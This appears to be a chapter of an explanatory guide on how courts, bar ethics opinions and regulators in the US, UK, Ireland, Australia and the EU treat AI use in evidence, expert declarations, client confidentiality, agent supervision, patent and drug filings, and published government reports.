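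In *Concord Music v. Anthropic* (2025), a copyright case about song lyrics, Anthropic's lawyers introduced a citation error into a declaration by Olivia Chen, one of the company's data scientists, about how large a sample of Claude's conversations Anthropic should hand over. One of the lawyers had found a real article that supported her and asked Claude to format the citation. Claude gave the right journal, year and link but the wrong title and authors, and the lawyers' check missed the errors. Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen struck the passage that relied on the article and said the error damaged the credibility of the whole declaration.

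A declaration about substance would probably not have exposed that mistake, because the opinion was Chen's and the software affected only a footnote. Experts therefore need to check their citations, as lawyers do, whatever they declare about AI.

In *Matter of Weber*, decided in October 2024 by a New York court that handles estates, an expert had used Microsoft Copilot to cross-check his estimate of the damages from a trustee's delay in selling a property in the Bahamas. He could not remember what he had typed or explain how Copilot worked. Judge Jonathan Schopf asked Copilot on three court computers what $250,000 invested in a particular fund at the end of 2004 would have been worth in January 2021. He got $949,070.97, $948,209.63 and a little over $951,000.

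Those answers differ by only about 0.3%, so the inconsistency would hardly have changed an award. The more serious problem was that the expert could not give the court anything to check. The judge also found other faults in the expert's calculations. He held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before they offer it, and that a hearing on its reliability should come first. Other New York judges need not follow the decision. It is unclear whether the Council's test would cover such a case, because if the cross-check changed none of the expert's figures, he could argue that it had not influenced them.

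AI's influence was easier to find in *Cornwall Council v M*, a 2026 family case in England. An independent social worker had used Copilot when assessing a parent and relatives who might care for the children. *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use* (So, 2026) reports that the judge concluded AI had influenced a significant part of the work and could not give it much weight. A parenting assessment depends on an experienced person's impressions, so the other side cannot check it by repeating a calculation.

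Mrs Justice Joanna Smith, who co-chaired the Council's working group, told experts at a conference in November 2026 not to wait for a new rule. She advised them to check, once instructed, whether they may use AI at all, since data protection or intellectual property may prevent it, and to discuss any planned use with the solicitors. Experts who fail to disclose their use of AI can expect searching questions in cross-examination. She expects the future declaration to cover the method and why AI was suitable for it, and to name the tool only in exceptional cases. Her main worry was the loss of independent judgment, which she described as "the outsourcing of your opinions to an AI agent".

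In *Weber*, the name and version of the tool would have been useful, because anyone trying to repeat a result needs them. The prompts would help too, but whether the other side can demand an expert's prompts depends on privilege.

### Machine evidence with no expert

Parties sometimes want to offer an AI program's output as evidence without an expert to explain it. One example, from Law360, is a program's analysis of whether two works in a copyright case are substantially similar. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, US federal judges consider whether expert testimony would help the judge or jury, whether it rests on enough facts, and whether the expert used reliable methods and applied them reliably. Proposed Rule 707 would apply the same tests to machine-generated evidence offered without an expert, but would exempt output from "basic scientific instruments".

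Proposed Rule 707 has stalled and has no legal force. The public could comment from August 2025 to February 2026, and the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Meeting Agenda* (2026) records two hearings and more than 70 written comments. In June 2026 its parent committee sent the draft back for revision and further study, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. In August, LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reported that the drafters planned a small conference for the autumn.

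The American Bar Association calls the rule redundant, while the American Association for Justice, a trial lawyers' group, calls it too broad. The first objection has some force, because a judge can already refuse evidence that nobody can show to be accurate. The rule would also have made no difference in *Kohls* or *Concord*, where a person gave the evidence. It might help when a self-represented litigant hands the judge a chatbot's analysis of a contract or a photograph, because the judge would have a specific test to apply. But such a litigant could seldom pass that test without hiring an expert, which they could not afford.

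### Four hard cases

The rules are easiest to apply in extreme cases. For cases in between, it helps to ask whether an earlier version of the witness's account exists to compare with the final text.

Transcription is the simplest case. According to Whittaker's *Court documents and AI*, the Council's interim report treated transcription, spelling correction and accessibility software as administrative uses that need no declaration. For transcription, that seems right if somebody keeps the recording, because speech software can insert words that nobody said, and a witness who rereads the transcript months later may accept them.

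When a witness statement is translated, the earlier version is the statement in the witness's own language. The interim report left translation to the existing rule, under which a translator certifies the English text. Software can't take responsibility for a translation, so a person who knows both languages still has to sign. Machine translation can save that person time, but it can't replace them when nobody else in the case speaks the language.

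The line is harder to draw for edits to a non-native speaker's statement. Suppose a witness writes "He come to me fast and I fear". Changing this to "He came towards me fast and I was afraid" alters the grammar and very little else. A chatbot might equally produce "He approached me aggressively and I feared for my safety", which adds a claim about the man's manner and sounds like a legal test for self-defence. New South Wales allows software that only corrects spelling or grammar but bans rephrasing, and many chatbots correct and rephrase at once. The Irish declaration also rules out rephrasing. The Council's wording would probably allow the first edit but not the second.

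In the last case, a chatbot interviews the witness and then writes up the answers. The wording of a question can change what people remember, so the chatbot can influence the evidence before it drafts anything. In a 2024 experiment, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues showed 200 people a video of a crime and asked some of them misleading questions. Those questioned by a generative chatbot formed more than three times as many false memories as the control group, and 1.7 times as many as people who answered the same questions in a survey. The experiment shows what a bad interviewer can do, but because its questions were deliberately misleading, it does not measure how often ordinary chatbots cause false memories. A witness interviewed this way could not safely sign the Council's declaration, even if she had typed every word in the statement.

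However, a chatbot keeps a transcript, which human interviewers often don't. This mattered in an English rape trial where the complainant had used AI to prepare for cross-examination. The complainant's phone held a summary of the night and a list of likely questions with suggested answers. The trial judge saw this as coaching and halted the case. Legal Futures' *Civil and criminal courts put focus on witnesses' use of AI* (2026) reports that the Court of Appeal reversed that ruling in 2026 because the jury could see all the AI material and judge the answers against it. The complainant had also recorded the main account long before using AI. Lady Justice King still said that witnesses should be "firmly discouraged" from preparing in this way.

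### Who bears the cost of these rules

A company's witness usually has a solicitor who interviews her, drafts her statement and improves the English. Someone without a lawyer might use a chatbot for the same help, and would then be unable to sign the proposed declaration. The usual justification for this difference is that solicitors have professional duties and work under limits. The law firm Pinsent Masons points to an existing English rule that a statement must not go further than the record of what the witness said. But many statements still read as if a lawyer wrote them, and the declaration would not change that practice.

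Keers similarly objects that the Northern Ireland direction gives litigants in person the same duties as everyone else, but not necessarily the means to meet them. People with dyslexia or limited English are especially likely to need help with writing. Like AI declarations in briefs, a strict rule also burdens honest people most. A witness who admits that a chatbot fixed her grammar may be questioned about it, while one who used a chatbot to invent a detail can sign without disclosing that use.

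Victoria's proposal avoids much of this by asking witnesses only to confirm that the statement is accurate and represents their view. But people readily accept a fluent version of their own story, so a sincere witness could confirm "approximately 9 p.m." without noticing that she had been unsure of the time.

A fairer rule would let witnesses use AI for help with language if they keep their first account, in its original words and language, and say what the software changed. The Supreme Court of Ireland's *Guidance on using AI in court proceedings* already leaves some room for this by letting witnesses adapt the declaration "as appropriate". Keeping the first account takes no extra work if the witness typed it into a phone, and it protects her if the other side later accuses her of letting AI write her evidence.

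## Duties to clients: consent, confidentiality and supervision

A client usually gives her lawyer her first account of events in confidence. If the lawyer pastes it into a chatbot to tidy the grammar, a judge will want to know whether the wording changed, but the client may care more about where her account was sent. In the United States, most guidance on lawyers' duties to clients when using AI comes from ethics opinions.

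### What an ethics opinion is

Each US state licenses its own lawyers and sets its own rules of professional conduct, usually through its highest court. Most states adapt the Model Rules of the American Bar Association (ABA), a voluntary national body that can't discipline anyone. An ethics opinion is a bar committee's view of how the rules apply to a particular situation. Regulators can reprimand, suspend or disbar a lawyer for breaking a rule, but in most states ethics opinions are only advisory.

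Florida's Opinion 24-1 on generative AI is non-binding, according to LawNext's *Florida Bar Ethics Opinion OKs Lawyers’ Use of Generative AI* (2024). Once the Georgia Supreme Court approves an advisory opinion, the opinion binds every lawyer in the state and has the same authority as the court's published decisions. The State Bar of Georgia's *Formal Advisory Opinion No. 24-1 Issued Pursuant to Bar Rule 4-403* (2026) announced one such approval that August.

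Breaking professional conduct rules can lead to discipline separate from a judge's sanctions. The Washington State Bar Association's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Tools in Law Practice* (2025), Advisory Opinion 202505, describes *People v. Crabill*, a 2023 Colorado case in which a lawyer filed a motion with fictitious AI citations, discovered the problem and did not tell the judge. Colorado disciplined the lawyer for breaching duties of competence, diligence and candour.

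### Opinion 512, duty by duty

The ABA's ethics committee issued Formal Opinion 512 in July 2024. It applies existing duties to generative AI.

To meet their duty of competence, lawyers need a reasonable understanding of what an AI tool can do and how it fails, and they must keep that knowledge current. How much of the output they must check depends on the tool and the task.

**Candour.** The standard is firmer for court papers. Before submitting anything, a lawyer must review the AI's analysis and citations and correct any errors.

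**Confidentiality.** The duty of confidentiality covers all information relating to the client's case, which is much more than privilege protects. Before entering any of it into an AI tool, a lawyer must weigh the risk that outsiders, or colleagues who don't know it is confidential, will see it. A tool that learns from one client's documents could reveal their contents to a colleague working for another client. The committee therefore requires the client's informed consent before a lawyer enters such information into a "self-learning" tool, one that uses what people type to shape its later output. To get that consent, the lawyer must explain why she wants to use the tool, what information it will receive, how others might use that information against the client, and what the client gains. A standard clause in the engagement letter is not enough.

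**Communication.** The committee didn't try to list every situation in which a lawyer must mention AI, but it gave several.

| Situation | Must the lawyer tell the client? | Must the client give informed consent? |
|---|---|---|
| The client asks about AI use | Yes | No |
| The engagement terms or the client's guidelines require disclosure | Yes | Only if those terms require it |
| Client information will go into a self-learning tool | Yes, in advance | Yes |
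| AI output will influence a significant decision, for example by predicting the outcome of a lawsuit | Yes | Not for that reason alone |
| AI use affects the basis or reasonableness of the fee | Yes | Not for that reason alone, but the lawyer must explain any charge for the tool |
| The lawyer brainstorms without entering client information | Usually not | No |

In its discussion of communication, the committee words the consent requirement more broadly, without limiting it to self-learning tools. A cautious lawyer could read that passage as covering every tool.

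**Supervision.** Managing lawyers must set clear policies on AI, and supervisors must make reasonable efforts to see that lawyers and staff follow them.

**Fees.** A lawyer who bills by the hour may charge for time spent writing prompts and reviewing the results, but not for the time the software saved. The Washington committee gives the example of a lawyer who reviews a contract in two hours with AI but bills the ten hours it would once have taken. The New York State Bar has also told lawyers not to bill for time saved or for learning a new tool, according to Law360's *NY State Bar Says Attys Can't Bill Time Saved By AI*.

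### Where the states differ on consent

The hardest case for a consent rule is a tool that a firm buys under a contract that keeps the firm's data confidential and bars the vendor from training on it. Opinion 512 probably requires no consent for such a tool, because it does not learn from what lawyers enter. The Oregon bar took a similar position in Formal Opinion 2005-205, which it issued in 2025 despite the number. That opinion separates "open" tools, whose providers may reuse what lawyers enter, from "closed" ones, and calls for informed consent for open tools.

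The Washington committee went further in the lawyer's favour, saying that a lawyer may not need to discuss a tool with the client at all if it is designed for legal practice and its contract protects confidentiality. In one of the opinion's examples, however, Lola, an injury lawyer, uses a legal drafting tool that her firm bought and tested, and the committee faults her for not telling her client or getting his consent. The opinion doesn't say whether the tool's contract protected confidentiality, so the reason for the different result is unclear.

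The online tracker Legal AI Governance (2026) summarises Alaska's Opinion 2025-1, adopted in April 2025, as requiring informed consent before client confidences go into AI tools. The summary mentions no exception for closed tools.

The Mississippi Bar's *Ethics Opinion No. 267* (2024) seems to adopt two tests for client consent. Under its discussion of confidentiality, a lawyer should seek consent if she still sees a risk after taking reasonable precautions. Under its discussion of communication, she must obtain consent whenever she gives confidential information to a third-party provider. Almost every AI tool belongs to a third party, so the second test would require consent for nearly any AI use that involves confidential information.

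The Alabama State Bar's Formal Opinion 2026-01, *Artificial Intelligence Use* (2026), requires client consent only when the lawyer can't eliminate the confidentiality risk. It also advises lawyers to consider telling clients when AI drafts papers for a court or an opponent, when client information enters an AI tool, or when AI may affect the fee. A lawyer whose client asks about AI must answer honestly.

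The narrower consent rule seems better. Lawyers have kept client files with cloud providers for years under contracts much like these, and clients who must approve every piece of software will soon sign without reading. Telling clients about the software still seems worthwhile, since it takes only a sentence and lets those with strong views object.

### Agents that act over many steps

The Alabama bar describes an AI agent that, without further input from the lawyer, notices a new case file, drafts a response to the other side's request for documents, emails it to the client, enters the deadline in the calendar and updates the firm's records. The email can't be taken back once the agent sends it, whereas a bad draft does no harm until someone uses it.

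Errors also accumulate. If an agent has an independent 1% chance of a mistake (a made-up rate) at each of 20 steps, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. The Alabama bar tells lawyers not to use agents on client matters without "a documented human review checkpoint before any action". Lawyers should also define in writing which tasks the agent may perform alone, and audit its activity logs.

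Taken literally, those two instructions conflict, because an agent that needs approval before any action can't perform a task alone. A lawyer who has to approve 20 steps, most of them database searches, will start approving them without looking. A more workable rule would require prior approval for steps that send something outside the firm or can't be reversed, such as emails, filings and settlement offers, and have the lawyer review the rest afterwards.

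California's 2026 guidance instead ties the amount of oversight required to the AI agent's autonomy. It bars lawyers from letting agents give legal advice or prepare and file court papers without meaningful supervision and review. It also warns that agents may have standing access to a firm's email and client files (Mohebbi and Brewer, 2026, *Request for Approval and Publication of Updated 2026 Practical Guidance*). This access makes consent harder, because a client who agreed to let a tool summarise one contract has not agreed to let an agent read every email about her case.

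Other bars have concentrated on particular tasks:

- In February 2026 the Oregon bar allowed agents to gather information from prospective clients, with qualifications, according to NWSidebar's *New Oregon State Bar Opinion on Using AI Agents for Client Intake* (2026).
- A proposed Florida opinion would bar agents from taking depositions (questioning witnesses under oath before trial), negotiating claims or doing anything that needs a lawyer's own judgment, reports Robert (2026), in *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines*.
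- New York's bar gave agents a guideline of their own in the New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which its House of Delegates approved on 31 October.

In May 2025, the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, authorised Garfield.Law, a firm that uses AI to help businesses recover small debts through the courts. The software needs the client's approval for each step, and it can't propose case law because the regulator considers the risk of invented material high. Named solicitors are accountable for everything it produces. A client can decide whether to send a demand letter but usually can't judge whether it gets the law right, so client approval can't replace the solicitors' checks.

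### Can experience with a tool replace checking?

In the most disputed passage of Opinion 512, on competence, the ABA committee wrote that a tool designed for legal work "may require less independent verification or review", particularly if the lawyer's experience gives her a reasonable basis for relying on it. In its example, a lawyer who needs summaries of many long contracts first checks the tool's summaries of a few against the originals. If those summaries are accurate, she need not read all the other contracts. The Mississippi committee adopted the passage, reasoning that if lawyers must repeat all of a tool's work by other means, "there is no point in using those tools in the first place".

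National Law Review's *American Bar Association and Mississippi Bar Are Giving Lawyers Flawed AI Guidance* (2026) criticizes this guidance on several grounds. Vendors update their tools constantly, so a lawyer's experience from last month may not apply to the current version, and Opinion 512 calls the technology a "rapidly moving target". The opinion also cites the Stanford study in which commercial legal tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of questions. The committee also didn't ask whether the sample of contracts was representative or how much a missed clause would cost.

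Experience is evidence, but it takes a lot of it to show that errors are rare. A tool that errs on 17% of questions still has about a 16% chance of giving ten good answers in a row. More generally, if a lawyer has checked *n* outputs and found no errors, the highest error rate *p* that remains reasonably compatible with that record satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

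The lawyer in the article's example has "never personally seen" her tool invent a case, but that is evidence only if she checked its citations. Even if she checked 300 and found them all correct, the true error rate could still be about 1%. At that rate, a brief with 40 citations has a 33% chance of containing at least one incorrect citation.

The Stanford figures are errors per question, so they don't measure how often a tool gets a citation wrong, but the calculation doesn't depend on them. No realistic amount of good experience with a tool would make it safe to file its citations unread. But a 1% error rate may be acceptable in a first pass through 2,000 leases to find those that mention subletting, and the sampling method in Opinion 512 is sensible there if the lawyer repeats it when the tool changes.

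The critics' example of a lawyer filing fake cases is weaker against the ABA's Opinion 512 than against the Mississippi opinion, because Opinion 512 separately requires lawyers to review citations before they reach a court. The Mississippi committee answered four questions, none of them about candour to the court, so its opinion contains the relaxed passage without the stricter one, though Mississippi lawyers still owe the court a duty of candour.

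### California's proposed rule

The State Bar of California wants to add citation checking to the state's rules on candour. In August 2025 the California Supreme Court asked the State Bar to consider moving its AI guidance into the official comments, which explain the rules, and to address AI agents as well. Under the proposed Comment [3] to Rule 3.3, a lawyer's duty of candour would include an obligation to "verify the accuracy and existence of cited authorities" before submission. The lawyer would have to ensure that none is "fabricated, misstated, or taken out of context", whether or not AI supplied it. "Taken out of context" would cover a real case cited for something it doesn't support, which Florida's "accurately cited" may not.

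That comment stayed the same after the first consultation, while others became weaker. The March draft, in the State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), would have required lawyers to independently review and verify any AI output. The June draft instead requires them to exercise professional judgment about inputs and outputs, and keeps mandatory verification for cited authorities, including those in advice to clients. The March draft also required lawyers to inform clients when AI posed a significant risk or materially affected the work, while the June draft asks them to evaluate what they need to communicate.

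The proposal is not in force. It is open for a third round of public comment until 12 January 2027 (State Bar of California, *Public Comment*), and the state supreme court will make the final decision. The legislature has separately taken up a bill that regulates lawyers' use of generative AI (Carolino, 2026, *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys' generative AI use*).

Colorado's supreme court approved AI amendments to the state's conduct rules on 8 January 2026, according to Colorado Lawyer's *The 2026 AI-Related Amendments to the Colorado Rules of Professional Conduct* (2026). A New York City Bar committee wants a national framework in the Model Rules, according to Law360's *NYC Bar Committee Calls For Nationwide AI Rules Framework*, but each state would still have to adopt it.

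### Three difficult instructions

The Washington committee accepts that clients may tell lawyers not to use particular tools, so a lawyer whose client forbids AI must comply, renegotiate or decline the work. As with court disclosure rules, it may be unclear which software counts as AI, so the lawyer should ask what worries the client. If she is worried about confidentiality, a search that reveals nothing about her case may be fine, but a closed tool won't reassure her if she doubts the quality of AI drafting. The lawyer can charge for the extra hours that manual work takes, but should say so at the start.

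A client who demands AI to save money can consent to the confidentiality risk, because the information is hers to reveal. But she can't excuse the lawyer from checking citations in a court filing, because the lawyer owes that duty to the court. The same limits apply when a client asks the lawyer to sign a brief that she wrote with a chatbot. Opinion 512 makes one concession on fees, which is that the lawyer may be able to bill for learning a specific tool if the client asks for it and they agree on the billing beforehand.

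An outside contractor, such as a freelance lawyer who drafts a motion, is harder to control. The Washington and Mississippi committees both extend the duty of supervision to contractors. The hiring lawyer can catch a false citation by checking the motion, but she cannot tell from it whether the contractor pasted the client's medical records into a free chatbot. Before sending the file, she therefore has to settle which tools the contractor may use and pass on any restrictions the client has set. If the contractor breaks them, she may be unable to answer truthfully when the client asks about AI.

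### What lawyers should write down

The Alabama opinion has the most detailed list of what lawyers should record for each client matter: the tool, the date, what they asked it to do, what it produced and how the supervising lawyer verified the result. The checklist at the end of the opinion shortens this to the tool, the task and the verification. Neither list includes the tool's version, although a lawyer who relies on past experience with a tool would need it to show that she was still using the same product. For AI agents, the bar adds the written limits on their tasks and the record of human review.

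Other committees ask mainly for records of agreements. Opinion 512 and the Washington opinion treat the engagement agreement as the place to record discussions about AI, the client's instructions and any consent. The Mississippi committee recommends putting billing terms for AI in writing. California's guidance goes further and addresses documenting a firm's internal controls, according to National Law Review's *Alabama State Bar Issues AI Ethics Guidance for Lawyers* (2026).

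The opinions give little guidance on how long to keep these records. The Alabama bar tells firms to adopt retention policies for AI logs and drafts but sets no period, and it warns that opponents may be able to demand them. The Washington and Mississippi committees discuss retention by vendors as a threat to confidentiality, but not how long lawyers should keep their own prompts and notes. These concerns conflict. A firm might choose a vendor because it deletes prompts at once, and then have no log to audit when an agent sends the wrong email. None of these opinions settles whether prompts and outputs belong to the client's file, which lawyers must usually keep for years and hand over on request.

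## Regulatory filings and official documents

Companies and their lawyers also use AI to draft filings to government agencies, where there is usually no opposing side. Agencies rely on applicants' honesty to save work. For example, the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) says that applicants' duty of candour lets it accept some of their statements as true without investigating.

### Papers filed at the US patent office

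The USPTO's *Guidance on Use of Artificial Intelligence-Based Tools in Practice* (April 2024) explains how the office's existing rules apply to AI. Applicants and their lawyers may use AI to draft anything they file. Under a regulation based on Rule 11, whoever presents a paper certifies that its factual statements are true to their own knowledge and that they have made a reasonable inquiry into the rest. The office states that relying on the accuracy of an AI tool does not count as a reasonable inquiry. If a paper breaks the rule, the office can strike it, end the proceeding or refer the lawyer for discipline.

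The signer must be a person and must enter the signature personally. AI tools also cannot hold an account on the patent office's filing system. An AI agent could therefore draft a whole application but could not properly file it without a person signing it. This gives the patent office the kind of human checkpoint that the Alabama bar wants for agents.

Some of the advice concerns mistakes that AI drafting makes more likely. Patent applications may include "prophetic examples", experiments that the inventor expects to work but has not run, and applicants must make sure readers can tell these from real results. Trademark applicants have to show their mark in actual use, so an AI-generated picture of a product on a shop shelf does not count as proof. Software can also add many references to the form that lists earlier inventions. The signer has to review them all and remove any that are irrelevant,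 since overloading an examiner can break the rules.

Applicants have no general duty to tell the patent office that AI drafted a document, unless the office asks. But they must disclose information that is material to patentability, meaning that it bears on whether the office should grant the patent. In the office's main example, AI drafts a patent claim and the lawyer knows that no person contributed significantly to it. The lawyer must disclose that fact, and the prompts and outputs may also be material.

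The law behind that example has changed. The USPTO's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) withdrew the earlier inventorship guidance in November 2025. The earlier guidance borrowed the courts' test for deciding which of several people are joint inventors. The office now treats AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment, and asks whether a person conceived the invention, which requires a definite and permanent idea of the complete invention.

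Suppose a chemist describes a steel coating for a patent application, and the drafting software adds a version for aluminium that she had never considered. The duty to disclose material information still applies, so she may have to tell the patent office if she claims the aluminium version without having conceived it. But the office presumes that the named inventors are the real ones, and it accepts that they may take ideas from AI. She could read the draft, understand the new version and sincerely believe that it is hers, and the examiner has no easy way to check. A competitor she sues for infringement years later may be the first person with a strong reason to question whether she conceived it.

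The USPTO has disciplined lawyers for false citations. *In the Matter of Anthony Matos* concerned a lawyer who had defended a trademark before its Trademark Trial and Appeal Board, one of the few places in the agency where an opponent reads the filings. The opponent pointed out three bad citations, and the Board found more, including two additional cases that did not exist. Matos said he found the cases through blog posts and articles and used generative AI only to learn how Board proceedings work. In March 2025 the USPTO publicly reprimanded him and ordered two hours of training on generative AI. His client still won, because the Board accepted his argument that an earlier agreement barred the challenge.

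Brian Mitchell represented a maker of ammunition magazines in a patent suit and filed a chart proposing how the court should read ten disputed terms. Such charts cite the patent's text and the applicant's correspondence with the examiner. Law360's *Calif. Atty Caught Using Claim Construction Made Up By AI* reports that Mitchell's chart had 48 of these citations and that he admitted AI had fabricated nearly all of the chart. The USPTO publicly reprimanded him in August 2026, according to Nikolaidis's *USPTO Issues Its First AI-Predicated Discipline Order* (2026).

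Kline (2026) reports in *In re Mitchell* that Mitchell had used one AI tool to draft the chart and another to review it. A second model can catch an invented quotation only if it can search the source. Searching case databases doesn't help check quotations from a patent's own record, and a reviewer without that record can judge only whether a citation looks plausible.

### Drug applications

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is more concerned with AI that produces evidence than with AI that writes text. FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), a draft issued in January 2025, proposes seven steps for showing that a model's output is credible enough for a particular use:

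1. Define the question that the model will help to answer.
2. Define the model's role and what other evidence will be used.
3. Assess the risk.
4. Plan how to show that the output is credible.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is good enough for this use.

The amount of work depends on the third step, which combines the model's influence on the decision with the harm a wrong decision could cause. The first two rows of the table below are the FDA's examples, and the third row applies the FDA's method to a drafting tool.

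| Use of AI | Model's influence | Harm from a wrong decision | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding alone which trial participants can go home after taking Drug A, which can cause a life-threatening reaction | High | High | High |
| Checking the fill level of every vial of Drug B, while staff also measure a sample from each batch | Low | High | Medium |
| Summarising patients' side effects for a submission, while a person compares each summary with the data | Low | High | Medium |

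Whether the third row falls under the FDA draft depends on what the AI does. The FDA excludes AI used for operational efficiency, such as "drafting/writing a regulatory submission", but only if the use does not affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of study results. Using AI to tidy the introduction to an application is clearly excluded. If the software condenses 200 patient histories and omits a case of liver damage, it affects how reliably the submission reports the study, whatever the company calls the task. The FDA encourages companies that are unsure to ask early.

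The FDA's list of covered uses supports this reading, because it includes processing reports of side effects after a drug goes on sale. Companies generally keep the documentation for that work themselves and show it to the agency on request, for example during an inspection.

The draft is not binding, and the US health department's website still listed it as a draft in July 2026. In January 2026 the FDA and its European counterpart jointly published ten principles for using AI in drug development, including a risk-based approach (Al-Faruque, 2026, *EMA, FDA issue joint AI guiding principles for drug developers*). FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* lists both documents. A company that uses AI only to polish prose therefore has no FDA instruction to disclose this, but it remains responsible for what it submits.

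### Nuclear licensing

Nuclear regulators receive some of the longest applications. In July 2025 Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, announced that it would use Microsoft's AI to assemble the engineering and safety reports that developers need for construction permits and operating licences, and that people would check the results. Supporters expect this to shorten a process that takes years.

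Heidy Khlaif of the AI Now Institute, a research group that often criticises the AI industry, objected that licensing is a process and not a set of documents. Engineers sometimes discover that a cooling system might fail while writing out why it will not. If software produces a fluent account first, they instead look for mistakes in an argument that already seems finished. The objection is weaker for material that engineers have already settled, such as a site description repeated across several reports. A sensible division would let software compile such passages and require the responsible engineers to write the safety reasoning themselves.

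### Reports that governments publish

In July 2025 Australia's employment department published a Deloitte review of the system that penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. The department had agreed to pay the consultancy about A$440,000 for it. Christopher Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the review credited a law professor with a book she had not written. The review also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment on an earlier welfare scandal.

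The Australian Financial Review reported the errors in August. In October the department posted a corrected version, which disclosed that Deloitte had used a tool based on GPT-4o. Deloitte repaid the last instalment of its fee. The department said the recommendations had not changed, but Rudge noted that the new version replaced some of the invented references with several real ones each. This suggested to him that the original claims had not been based on any particular source.

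That criticism also applies to corrected court briefs. Replacing a false reference with a real one makes the footnote accurate, but it doesn't show that anyone read the source before writing the sentence.

Two months before the Deloitte review appeared, the White House published a report by its Make America Healthy Again commission on chronic disease in children. The news site NOTUS found that seven of the cited studies did not exist. Katherine Keyes, an epidemiologist named as the lead author of one, said she had not written it. The Washington Post found that some of the web addresses contained a tag that ChatGPT attaches to its references. The White House blamed "formatting issues" and replaced the false references, without saying whether AI had been involved.

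It would have taken luck to find these errors by spot-checking. The report had 522 footnotes. If seven were false, the chance that a reader who looked up *k* of them at random would find at least one is

$$1 - \binom{515}{k} \Big/ \binom{522}{k}$$

This is about 13% for ten footnotes and 51% for fifty. An agency that receives such a document should therefore check that every source exists and reserve its experts for judging whether the important sources support the claims. Software can do the first check cheaply if someone reviews its false alarms.

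Both reports were prominent enough to attract outside readers, who found the errors after publication. Few people would have reason to read the references in a routine report to a state insurance regulator.

### Two rulings that judges withdrew

Court rulings do get read closely, at least by the losing side. On 30 June 2025 Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey refused to dismiss a shareholder lawsuit against CorMedix, a drug company. A defence lawyer then wrote to tell him that the opinion misstated the outcomes of several cases and contained quotations that did not appear in the decisions cited. Neals withdrew the opinion in July. By then, plaintiffs in a similar lawsuit had cited it as authority.

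Also in July, Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in schools. His order named parties who were not in the case, misquoted the law and relied on witness declarations that were not in the court's record. After the state's lawyers objected, he replaced the order, removed the original from the public docket and described the errors as clerical.

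Neither judge publicly mentioned AI until October, after Senator Chuck Grassley had asked about it. Neals said a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research, against his chambers' policy. Wingate said a law clerk had used the AI search tool Perplexity to help draft the order. Both said the drafts had gone out before the usual review.

The false material in Payne's case came from the prosecutor's draft and went unnoticed for six months, whereas here it came from the judges' own staff and the losing lawyers spotted it within weeks. Rule 11 does not apply to judges, so a party who finds an invented quotation in a ruling can ask for a correction or appeal but cannot seek sanctions under that rule. Removing the original ruling from the docket, as Wingate did, makes it harder for the public to see what went wrong.

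Judge Neals put his AI policy in writing, while Judge Wingate now has a second clerk check each draft and requires printed copies of the cited cases. Wingate's change is more likely to catch the next error, because the intern in Neals's chambers had already ignored an unwritten ban.

### Writing regulations with AI

The US Department of Transportation plans to use AI to write regulations. ProPublica reported in January 2026, based on internal records and interviews with six staff members, that the department wanted to go from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days. Gregory Zerzan, its general counsel, told colleagues that Google's Gemini should produce a draft rule in 20 minutes or less. "We want good enough," he said, according to meeting notes. The department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule that was still unpublished.

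At a demonstration in December 2025, the presenter told more than 100 employees that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing rules. He asked the audience for a topic, and Gemini produced what looked like a notice of a proposed rule. One employee recalled that the text of the regulation itself seemed to be missing. The presenter was not very worried about invented material, because staff would proofread the output.

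Staff objected that mistakes in transport rules can kill people, and that writing them requires knowledge of the subject and existing law. Mike Horton, the department's former acting chief AI officer, compared the plan to having "a high school intern" write the rules. The department has lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since January 2025, including more than 100 lawyers, which leaves fewer people to catch errors.

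The public can usually comment on proposed rules, and people affected by a final rule can challenge it in court, where the plan is most vulnerable. An agency gives its reasons in the preamble, the explanation published with a rule, and judges can strike down a rule if the agency did not reason its way to it. The presenter dismissed much of the preamble as "word salad". An agency that decides first and then has software write a justification could struggle to answer questions that the justification doesn't cover.

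Bridget Dooling, a professor of administrative law at Ohio State University, thought the tools were worth trying, "with a lot of skepticism". They can do useful jobs that leave the reasoning to people, such as finding every existing regulation that uses a term the department wants to redefine.

### The European Union's label for unreviewed text

Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act covers published documents of this kind. Anyone who uses AI to generate or alter text published to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that they did so. No disclosure is necessary if the text went through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. Certain law enforcement uses are also exempt.

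The duty has applied since 2 August 2026. A package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus gave some companies more time to add machine-readable marks to AI output, but *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, confirms that the delay does not extend to the other transparency duties. The European Commission's guidelines on these duties came out on 20 July (*Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems*, 2026). They are not binding but are meant to shape how national authorities enforce the rules, according to Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

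Suppose a consultancy had written the Deloitte review for a ministry in Dublin, and the ministry published it in autumn 2026. A review of how the state treats jobseekers is very likely a matter of public interest. The draft guidelines from May interpret "public interest" broadly, to include public administration, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Deepfakes, Chatbots, AI-Generated Text*. The ministry could argue that it commissioned the review for its own use, but that would be hard to reconcile with publishing it on its website.

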